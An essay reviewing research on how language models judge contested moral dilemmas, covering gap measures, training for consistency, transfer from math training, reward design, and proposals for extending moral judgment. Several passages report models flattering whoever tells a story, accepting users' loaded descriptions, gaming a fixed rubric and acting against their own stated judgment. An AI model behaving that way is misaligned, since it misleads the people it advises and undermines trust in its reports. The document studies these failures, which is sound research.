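*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied dilemmas that ETHICS would have excluded. The researchers collected posts from AITA, had a model rewrite them to remove signs of their origin, and kept only those the model no longer recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each. They divided the dilemmas into five nearly equal groups by level of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%.

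They asked each of ten models about every dilemma as many times as there were human judgments. Their measure was the difference between two proportions:

gap = |share of people who said "acceptable" − share of model answers that said "acceptable"|

The best individual models differed from people by about 25 percentage points on average, and a panel that combined the models differed by 22. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed. In the most divided dilemmas, it grew to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable."

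These figures can't establish that models judge settled cases well and contested ones badly, because a perfect judge would show the same decline. A judge who always gave the correct verdict would have a gap of 5 points on a dilemma where 95% of people agreed with that verdict, and 45 points where only 55% did. In the most divided group, a judge who called each act acceptable in exactly half of its answers, without reading the dilemmas, would never be off by more than 10 points and would score better than every model.

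The measure tests how well models represent the range of human opinion, which is what Russo and colleagues wanted to know. They think people facing hard decisions benefit from hearing several views. But most users ask once and get one answer, so a model that perfectly matched a 70–30 split in opinion would tell 70% of the people in the same situation that they had acted acceptably and the rest that they had not.

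The researchers also compared the reasons that people and models gave. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, and autonomy alone made up 22.3%. For people, the top ten made up only 35.2%. A judge that almost always appeals to autonomy could miss considerations that decide a case, though these figures don't show that the models' verdicts were wrong.

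Russo and colleagues then added values to the prompts, drawn at random according to how often people mentioned them when discussing similar topics. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most divided dilemmas. They calculated those frequencies from the human explanations in the same dataset, so the improvement might be smaller on other datasets. The method also relies on people's reasoning about contested cases rather than generalizing from settled ones.

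### Training that makes verdicts more consistent

Contested cases have no answer key, so a developer might instead reward good arguments and hope that better verdicts follow. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma model. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that a person could fulfill separately but not together. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then compared every pair in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments that won.

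The model became more consistent after training. On the ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, reversing the order of the two options changed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and the trained model's verdict 6.6% of the time. The trained model also used words such as "must" and "should" more often, and words such as "because" and "though" less often.

The model's judgment did not improve in the other tests. In one, the researchers presented everyday conflicts from both sides to see whether the model would agree with whoever was telling the story. It did so almost as often after training (44.0% of the time) as before (45.3%), so both the woman and her friend might hear that they were in the right. The trained model was also somewhat more likely to accept a user's questionable description of a situation.

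In another test, models had to match fables with their morals, and accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This is the only one of the three tests with an answer key, but it measures how well a model interprets stories. The drop does not show that the model's verdicts on contested cases got worse, since nobody could score those. The researchers also trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once.

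Still, the experiment warns against treating consistency as strong evidence that a judge is reliable, even though inconsistency can reveal that it isn't. The stability of verdicts is one of the few things developers can measure on contested cases, and here it improved without better judgment. It was also easy to produce. Showing the untrained model four chosen examples reduced verdict changes to 2.1%, but made the model much more willing to accept users' descriptions.

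De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that their logic program could confirm that two duties conflict but could not represent one as outweighing the other. Their example, whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, resembles the accident case Ross discussed in 1930.

### From agreed dilemmas to divided ones

Russo and colleagues' dataset would allow a more direct experiment. Researchers could finetune a model on the 323 dilemmas with at least 90% agreement and test whether it predicts the majority's verdict on the rest. This would show whether nearly unanimous cases carry information about how most people make closer trade-offs, though not whether the majority is right. If those cases are too lopsided to carry that information, training on them should do little to improve the model's predictions.

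The researchers would have to compare the trained model with the original, because pretraining has already exposed it to many opinions about such conflicts. They would also need a copy trained on the same number of unrelated questions in the same format, since practice with the format alone can raise a score.

The most divided dilemmas would be the least informative in this test. With 32 judgments, a 17–15 majority could easily have gone the other way, so the label is close to random. The groups with 60% to 80% agreement would work better, because their majorities are more stable but a substantial minority still disagrees. Even then, AITA commenters may be uninformed, and some of the disagreement may come from people who read the story too quickly.

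## Whether training on mathematics and code improves moral judgment

Contested moral cases have no answer key, so developers might hope that training on mathematics and code will improve moral judgment. A model that has learned to reason carefully about proofs and programs might also reason carefully about whether to break a promise for the sake of a stranger's job interview. Training on verifiable tasks does improve some other abilities. There is less evidence about moral judgment, and most of it concerns which considerations a model mentions.

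### How a model learns from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs the code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
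4. The process repeats with other problems.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, write the quantity to be maximized as

expected reward = E[verifier(y, y*)]

where y is the model's final answer and y* is the correct one. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

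The reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by good reasoning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, say this is why it is hard to work out which steps deserve credit. Over thousands of problems, training still tends to favor good reasoning because it produces correct answers more often.

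### What mathematical training does for other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning from correct answers, and others learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. To measure transfer, they divided the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

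transferability index = (gain on other tasks / gain in mathematics) × 100

On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, the index was 29.3 after reinforcement learning. Training on the larger model's step-by-step reasoning considerably worsened performance on these tasks, giving an index of −41.2.

The positive figure depends heavily on one conversational benchmark, CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. CoQA accounts for about 88% of the gain, and without it the index would be about 5. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and outputs much less than imitation did. This suggests that mathematical training with reinforcement learning might leave a model's existing moral knowledge mostly intact, but not that it would improve that knowledge. None of their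 benchmarks tested moral judgment.

A newer study separates two things that usually change together, the questions a model practices on and the way its answers earn rewards. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 questions each. The questions came from competition mathematics, a mixture of mostly scientific subjects, or ordinary chat. The reward came either from a checker with access to the correct answer or from a reward model trained on people's preferences, which never saw a correct answer. This table gives some of their results, in percent:

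| Training questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
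| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics with a checker improved chat less, giving 45% of the gain from chat training on one chat benchmark and 71% on the other. More checkable data did not seem to help, since an existing model trained on 46 times as many mixed questions scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two chat benchmarks, about the same as the model trained on mathematics. Changing only the reward on mathematics questions also made little difference. Large improvements in chat required both open-ended questions and a reward model.

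If moral judgment resembles chat, training on mathematics would help up to a point, and further progress would require training on moral questions with a reward that depends on the quality of the answers. But the comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the chat benchmarks measure which answer another language model prefers, and the reward model used in chat training was also trained on preferences. Chat training therefore optimized for something close to what the benchmarks measure. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the gaps were smaller but the order was the same. The models were also small and answered without extended reasoning.

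Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, had less success training on open-ended questions alone. Their models rarely learned to reflect or backtrack, and wrote longer and longer answers. The researchers mixed in about 300,000 questions from mathematics and science, and penalized answers that were much longer than the reasoning before them. This doesn't quite contradict the newer result, because Yin and colleagues measured whether answers improved, while Zeng and colleagues looked for extended reasoning. The growth in answer length is a useful warning for contested ethics, where a long and polished answer can easily pass for a thoughtful one.

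### Reasoning models on moral questions

*MoReBench* (2025) makes the most direct claim about ethics. It reports that models' scores on mathematics, code and science benchmarks failed to predict how well they did on its 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

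The scores are designed not to measure whether a verdict is correct. In 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets of arguments received nearly the same average score (0.53 and 0.55). An answer that tells the woman to keep her promise could therefore score as well as one that tells her to break it.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* also underestimates models, because an essay on a dilemma will naturally leave out some relevant points. They instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing the list of criteria, then used a model judge to measure how much of the philosophers' list appeared in each model's list. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of it, compared with scores of about 70 for their essays.

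They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After other models rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of that rise was expected, because more general criteria are easier to meet, but the original scores clearly depended heavily on wording. This weakens the finding that mathematical ability doesn't predict moral reasoning, because a noisy measure can hide a real relationship.

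The results for small models are more informative about transfer. Mistral 7B, an early open model far weaker at mathematics than current frontier models, captured 85.7% of the philosophers' criteria, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four small models captured at least 81%. If a model that weak can list most of the relevant considerations, the ability probably comes mainly from pretraining, and little of it from practice on proofs. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, since a list of fairly generic points might match many criteria without much insight into the case.

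The small models did worse at using considerations, which is harder than listing them. Their essays scored between 53.5 and 58.4 under the original criteria. Training on verifiable tasks could plausibly help models organize the considerations they list. But the small and large models differ in much besides mathematical training, so comparing them can't show that it does.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* removes some of those differences by comparing each model with itself, with extended reasoning on and off (low and minimal for Gemini). Reasoning changed the verdict on only 1% to 9% of the 100 scenarios. On the 21 scenarios where the five models had disagreed, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, though this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. On four scenarios where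 all five had agreed, one model changed its verdict.

Reasoning also made some models more consistent. The study included ten cases, each in three versions that varied details such as a person's race or nationality. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten cases without reasoning and on one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two inconsistent cases to one. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that careful reasoning helps a model treat similar cases alike.

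*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that two models sometimes acted against their own moral judgment. When they first thought about what was at stake, their choices moved closer to that judgment, and more so than after an unrelated task of the same length. This helps if the judgment is sound, but if the model is wrong about the interview, the same process would make it act on the mistake more reliably.

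Neither study compares a model before and after mathematical training. To isolate the effect of that training, researchers could train copies of one base model differently, as Yin and colleagues did, and then ask every copy the same moral questions.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Developers who want to train directly on open-ended questions need a substitute for y*. Each of the main options can assign a reward to an answer about the interview, but which answers it rewards depends on a moral choice someone has already made.

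Yu and colleagues still use a reference answer but do without a program to check it. After the model has written its reasoning, they replace its final answer with the reference answer and measure how probable the model finds each word or word fragment in it. The reward is the average of these probabilities, minus the same average without any reasoning:

reward = r(with reasoning) − r(without reasoning), kept between 0 and 1

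This works well for questions whose correct answers can be phrased in many ways. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.1% with it on four benchmarks outside pure mathematics, compared with 54.7% with a rule-based checker.

Suppose the reference answer for the interview is "She should keep her promise." If the model's reasoning raises the probability of that answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is 0.3. If the reference answer is instead "She should break her promise," the same reasoning lowers that answer's probability to about 0.2 and earns no reward. The method therefore rewards whatever reasoning leads to the verdict someone chose beforehand and gives no reward for good arguments on the other side.

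Graders can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria like those in *MoReBench*, without choosing a verdict. For the interview, a rubric might encourage thoroughness by giving points for asking whether anyone else can help the friend and whether the stranger could take a taxi. But if it gives 3 points for recognizing the friend's claim and 1 for recognizing the stranger's loss, the model also learns that the friend's claim matters more. Equal points would be neutral only if the two matter equally.

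Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric without improving. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a small model to write fiction. Its reward rose steadily, but its stories did not consistently improve. Their method instead adds a new criterion every 100 training steps and gives the newest criterion half of the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model compares the new model's outputs in pairs, and each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. People preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and the method also improved answers to health questions.

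This method relies on a model often being able to recognize a better story than it can write, an advantage it may not have in contested moral cases. Suppose the model writes eight equally well-argued answers about the interview, four for keeping the promise and four for breaking it, and the judge prefers "keep" in 55% of mixed pairs. The "keep" answers then win about 53% of their comparisons and the "break" answers about 47%. Training would push the model toward "keep" at every step, based only on a slight leaning that the original model already had.

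Other model judges have similar problems. Pan and colleagues note that such judges tend to favor their own outputs and that the order of the answers can affect their verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes models that use the same elevated moral language whichever principles they appeal to, so a judge that rewards this style might be a poor measure of the underlying reasoning. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, rewards for winning arguments made verdicts more consistent but did not improve judgment.

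A developer can also write a moral theory into the judge's instructions. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score models' moral reasoning from 0 to 4, partly for consistency with deontology. Nobody had checked the judge's scores against human moral judgments. In the interview case, such a judge would probably favor answers that treat the promise as binding, and a utilitarian judge would favor other answers.

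### Better reasoning with the same weights

Skills learned on verifiable tasks could still improve a model's advice about the interview. Suppose the interview is 40 minutes away by car. A model might calculate that if the woman leaves her friend's house at 10:00 to drive the stranger there, she can be back by 11:20, and the friend will finish only a little later than planned. She may not need to choose between helping her friend and helping the stranger. People who disagreed because they imagined her missing the whole day might then agree.

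Reasoning practice might also help a model notice that it condemned the woman but excused a man who left a friend in the same situation, or that its advice relies on a taxi the stranger can't afford. But a model that reasons better will still sometimes miss a relevant consideration. Zhu and Lazar examined 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. The models contributed more unique points overall, but the philosophers contributed more about effects on careers and relationships, both of which matter for the interview.

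Even when the facts are clear and every consideration has been identified, someone still has to decide how much the friend's inconvenience counts against the stranger's chance of a job. Training on mathematics and code doesn't teach a model how to weigh the two, because the correctness of a proof or program doesn't depend on how much loyalty matters. The training might change the weighting by accident, but there is no reason to expect an improvement.

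The moral input could come from pretraining or from settled cases, and a model that reasons better might make fuller use of it. For example, it might detect that its verdicts on the $100 loan and the forgotten passport together rule out a rate it had been applying elsewhere. This is the most plausible way for mathematics to help with contested ethics, though it would help only where the settled verdicts limit the possible answers.

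## Proposals for extending moral judgment past the settled cases

Settled verdicts and good reasoning may still leave more than one possible answer about the job interview. Anyone who wants a model to advise the woman then needs a standard for good advice, and proposals differ on what it should be. Some aim for the true answer. Others aim for the answer people would accept after reflection, for advice that many people would recognize as wise, or for a fair account of the answers reasonable people give.

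### Philosophy that people would endorse on reflection

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith wants AIs to extend moral concepts in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. He calls this philosophy "human-like" rather than simply correct because he suspects that much of how we do ethics is specific to humans. Teaching an AI ethics may be more like raising it in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics, on which all rational beings might converge.

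Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. A model might be able to predict exactly what the woman would conclude about the interview after a month of careful thought, but advise her on some other basis. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, so he thinks disposition is the main problem. He treats it as a problem of eliciting a capability the model already has, which is what easy labels are supposed to do.

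His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but it is much less clear whether emotional rhetoric is. A highly capable AI would face many unclear cases, because it could predict how people would respond to different ways of putting things. Often it could not just ask them where the limit is, because they might not understand the situation, there might be no time, or their answer might depend on how the AI phrased the question. Phrasing could also affect the answer in the promise case. If the woman would keep the promise when the AI mentions her friend first and break it when the AI mentions the stranger first, asking her would not reveal a view she already holds.

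Carlsmith accepts that different people might refine their values in different ways. He compares asking whose philosophy an AI should do to asking whom it should be aligned with, and leaves both questions open. So if the woman and her friend would reach opposite verdicts after reflection, a model could do human-like philosophy on behalf of either. One critic adds that the range of human philosophies is very wide and includes that of the Aztecs, who practiced human sacrifice.

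Another objection is that AIs might surpass people in most fields while still being worse at philosophy, and by then it could be too late to stop relying on them, especially if they did not recognize this weakness. Carlsmith partly agrees, and thinks developers may need to invest early in AIs' philosophical ability. He suggests collecting examples of people extending a concept to a real situation as they face it, and running contained experiments in which AIs reflect on their values. He also points out that people often make philosophical mistakes and carry on regardless. He worries most about mistakes that we could not later correct.

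Supporters of a related idea, value generalization, want to directly build into AIs the ability to extend values to unfamiliar situations. They divide this ability into noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, choosing the concepts that matter in it, and weighing those concepts to reach a verdict. They think current language models are good at weighing concepts but too ready to accept the description they are given. One supporter described a plucked chicken to a Claude model as a small, pale, stupid fellow, and the model assumed it was a human. Similarly, a model told only that the woman had "abandoned a job seeker" might never check whether she had promised to be somewhere else.

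Success here means extending human values at least as well as a human would, but this again leaves open which human should be the standard. Supporters also admit that this ability would make AIs better at handling unfamiliar situations in general, and so more powerful.

### Reasoning methods chosen on checkable questions

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog aims for AI that can find the correct answers to important moral questions. The blogger gives odds of about 60% that people could, at least in principle, create such AI.

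Part of the argument is that people know many things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they leave the visible universe. Evolution did not select our ancestors for philosophical knowledge, but their general reasoning ability produced some anyway. Developers who deliberately train AIs to think clearly about philosophical questions might do better than evolution did.

Bentham's Bulldog considers a plan by Carl Shulman arguably the most promising:

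1. Train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions," or approaches to forming beliefs. One might put more weight on intuitions about cases, and another on general principles.
2. Find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, for example in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Ask the most successful ones about moral questions, and trust their answers.

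The hope here is that methods of reasoning will carry over, rather than moral verdicts. But the tests can only distinguish between constitutions that lead to different scores. Suppose two constitutions are identical except that under one, the AI treats intuitions about loyalty as evidence, and under the other, it treats them as bias. Loyalty has no bearing on proofs or chemistry, so the two AIs would presumably get the same scores, yet they might disagree about the interview.

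Bentham's Bulldog admits that reaching moral truth may require the right starting intuitions, which success in other domains might not provide. Bentham's Bulldog still argues that superintelligent AIs would at least lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem. Avoiding that bias could matter a great deal when millions of lives are at stake, but the interview involves only three people.

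In another plan from the post, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The resulting AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on graders being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. The post concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case the process would never lead to a single answer. Kilov and colleagues see "an acute bootstrapping problem" in using language models to judge moral competence. Burns and colleagues also used a series of chess models, each supervising the next, but they had the correct moves and could check whether the last model had improved.

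Bentham's Bulldog proposes using several methods and trusting them where they agree. Agreement between independent methods would be evidence, but if every AI learned how much loyalty matters from the same novels and forums, their agreement about the interview would mostly reflect those sources.

### Practical wisdom without a theory

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them in real situations, rather than a fixed set of correct values. Anthropic wants this practical wisdom to extend to moral uncertainty and disagreement.

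thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage in which Anthropic hopes that Claude, like a person, can be ethical without first resolving difficult philosophical questions. Anthropic wants many people from different ethical traditions to recognize Claude as sensible, nuanced and open-minded. A developer can roughly test this by showing Claude's advice to people from those traditions. But two advisers could both seem sensible and tell the woman opposite things, and an answer may seem wise only because it is tactful. Anthropic also worries that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail, which is the main reason it prioritizes safety over Claude's own ethical judgment.

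According to rickmossart's article *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, the constitution compares ethics to unsolved problems in mathematics. The comparison holds only if contested moral questions have answers, as mathematicians usually assume open problems do.

Critics of the constitution say that many of the values it lists, such as individual privacy and the right to self-determination, are typical of individualistic Western cultures, and that it contains little about building good communities. A model with this emphasis might tell the woman that the choice is hers. Her friend might think this answer misses the point of a promise.

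### Giving more than one answer

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. A contested case has no single human judgment to match. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) propose testing instead whether a model gives appropriate answers because of morally relevant considerations. They call this moral competence and distinguish it from mere moral performance.

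They want tests with unfamiliar cases that a model cannot answer by imitating its training data. According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed co-author Joshua May, one example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Researchers would also vary the details of each case, including some that matter morally, such as whether a lie to a spouse is meant to arrange a surprise party, and some that don't, such as the day the lie is told. Because moral norms differ between cultures, the team suggests that developing culturally specific evaluations may require a global effort. Such evaluations would help less when people within one culture disagree, as the woman and her friend might.

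In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar calls an answer to a moral dilemma reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. By this standard, "keep the promise" and "break it" could both count as successes. But he thinks an AI's judgments must also fit together, because otherwise nobody can predict what it will do in situations unlike those in its training.

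Lazar's team tested this with 100 statements, each written in seven versions that became steadily more choiceworthy. Models chose between each version and unrelated alternatives, and a coherent model should choose better versions more often. One base model scored 10% on the team's coherence measure, while the best models scored between 70% and 80%. Models seemed less coherent on statements further from their alignment training. Lazar suspects that training produces a coherent character only near the cases it covers, but his team has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model's moral views might be least coherent on the contested cases that differ most from its training data.

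Work on pluralistic alignment goes further and gives up the search for one answer that suits everyone. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, cite a distinction by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues between three versions. Each would handle the interview differently, and each leaves someone with a choice to make:

| Kind of pluralism | What the model says about the interview | What someone has to decide |
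|---|---|---|
| Overton | It gives both answers, with the reasons for each | Which answers are reasonable enough to include |
| Steerable | It gives the answer that fits a chosen moral outlook | Who chooses the outlook, and which ones are allowed |
| Distributional | If opinion is divided 70–30, it says "keep" 70% of the time and "break" 30% of the time | Whose opinions count |

These standards can conflict with other ideas of competence. If people are evenly divided about the interview, a model that answers "keep" exactly half the time would match them and have no gap on Russo and colleagues' measure. Libert and colleagues count the same behavior as a failure because each verdict is random.

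### Who decides what is defensible

An Overton-style answer seems best suited to someone who has to make up her own mind. But a developer who asks for "defensible" answers still needs a way to exclude indefensible ones. Public opinion is a poor guide on its own, since most people in many past societies would have considered slavery defensible.

Another way to set the limits is to count an answer as defensible if some view that supports it also gets the settled cases right. In the earlier example, the verdicts on the $100 loan and the forgotten passport limited the exchange rate to between 0.5 and 2. Breaking the promise for the interview was right if the rate was above 1.25, so both answers are defensible. If the friend had much more to lose, and the breach weighed 12 instead of 5, breaking the promise would require a rate above 3. The verdict on the loan rules that out, so keeping the promise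 would be the only defensible answer.

This use of settled cases is more modest than deriving a single verdict from them, and it requires less of the model. However, in a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, the method would have excluded the abolitionists.

Developers can also consult the public about principles. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements and agreed about most of them, although the analysis found two separate groups of opinion. The company turned the results into 75 principles for training a model. One is to choose the response that is "least dangerous or hateful." People can agree on that principle and still disagree about the interview, where neither answer is dangerous or hateful.

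Libert and colleagues credit Atoosa Kasirzadeh with the point that pluralistic alignment has to settle who has the authority to choose in each context, as well as which values to include. The woman might reasonably choose the outlook for advice about her own promise, but she would have much less claim to choose it for an AI that decides which patients receive organs.

### A made-up moral code with known answers

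Researchers could test whether easy moral cases teach a model to handle hard ones by inventing a moral code, since they would then know every correct answer. Suppose that under this code, a host's duty to a guest grows with each night the guest has stayed, and each favor owed to a neighbor counts as much as three nights. Thirty nights clearly outweigh one favor, and ten favors clearly outweigh one night. The researchers train a model on lopsided cases like these, then ask it to weigh eight nights against two favors. The model should favor the guest, because two favors count as much as six nights.

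The lopsided cases also fit a code in which each favor counts as five nights, and under that code the neighbor wins by 10 to 8. If the model had only the labels, a correct answer would therefore depend on its inductive bias. To imitate pretraining, the researchers could first train it on invented letters, stories and court records in which islanders follow the correct code without stating it. Training on the easy labels could then elicit what the model had learned from these texts. Comparing it with a second copy trained only on the labels would show how much the texts contributed. Other versions of the experiment could include reasons that interact, for example by having guests lose their claim if they lie about their names.

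Success would show that easy labels can draw out a moral code that a model has learned from text, but not that human ethics is a single code of this kind. The researchers could make the island more realistic by giving its writers different exchange rates, but then the question about the eight nights would have no correct answer unless they chose one.

*MoralReason*, which trained models to apply a chosen ethical framework, comes fairly close to this design. Agreement with the intended framework rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology on a normalized score. But the models had presumably already been trained on a lot of text about both frameworks, and the scenarios were highly ambiguous. The experiment therefore tested whether models can apply a framework to new cases, not whether they can learn one from easy cases alone.

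### Disputes that reflection has resolved

The historical test suggested earlier would use real moral questions, with a model trained only on text and verdicts from before a dispute ended. One candidate is marriage between Black and white people, which most Americans disapproved of in the 1950s and almost all now accept. The idea is practical, since researchers in history and finance have already trained language models on text from before a chosen date. But older text is scarce, and a model trained on it would be much weaker than frontier models.

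If 40 of the 50 disputes in the test ended with people accepting something they had once condemned, a model that always answered "permissible" would score 80%. The researchers should therefore include disputes that ended with people condemning something they had once accepted, such as children working in mines. They should also ask a copy of the model to predict future opinion. If the copy's predictions always matched the model's moral verdicts, the model's success might show only that it could tell which way opinion was moving.

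Even a very good result would come only from disputes that have ended. These may have been easier to resolve than current ones, perhaps because they depended on factual mistakes or on prejudices that conflicted with people's other principles. A model that does well on interracial marriage might have nothing useful to add about how to weigh loyalty against the welfare of strangers, which people have argued about for centuries.

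### Hard cases and cases without an answer

A further experiment could test whether a model can tell a hard question from an indeterminate one. The made-up code is useful here too, because researchers can leave gaps in it on purpose. The code might require a long calculation for a guest who stayed several times, but have no rule for guests who are also neighbors. For each question, the model could give a verdict, report that there is an answer it cannot find, or report that the code does not determine one. Even an epistemicist could accept the answer key, because the researchers decided where the gaps were.

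A model that always said the code gave no answer would get every gap right and every hard question wrong, so researchers should report the two scores separately. The hard questions and gaps should also be similar in length and wording so that the model cannot use style to tell them apart. Cases with missing facts need their own items, because they may have a clear answer once someone supplies the facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues already asked models what else they would want to know about a case.

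Libert and colleagues ran a related experiment on nine frontier models. In one scenario, an AI agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote an ambiguous version, in which acting and waiting are both defensible, and versions with extra facts that make one option clearly better, such as a manager's permission to act. They also paraphrased the scenario and varied the harm the leak could do. A competent model should make the same choice when the scenario is paraphrased, never switch back and forth as the harm increases, and choose the better option when there is one.

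No model met these standards in all three scenarios tested. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, so in the worst case the wording almost completely determined the verdict. But the agents could only act or wait, so they could not report that a case lacked an answer. The experiment tests whether a model's verdicts are stable enough to take seriously. A model would have to meet that requirement before anyone could trust its claim that a question is indeterminate.

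A model that passed both kinds of test could still be wrong about the interview. It would have learned to recognize gaps that people wrote into a code, and people disagree about whether human morality has a gap in the interview case.
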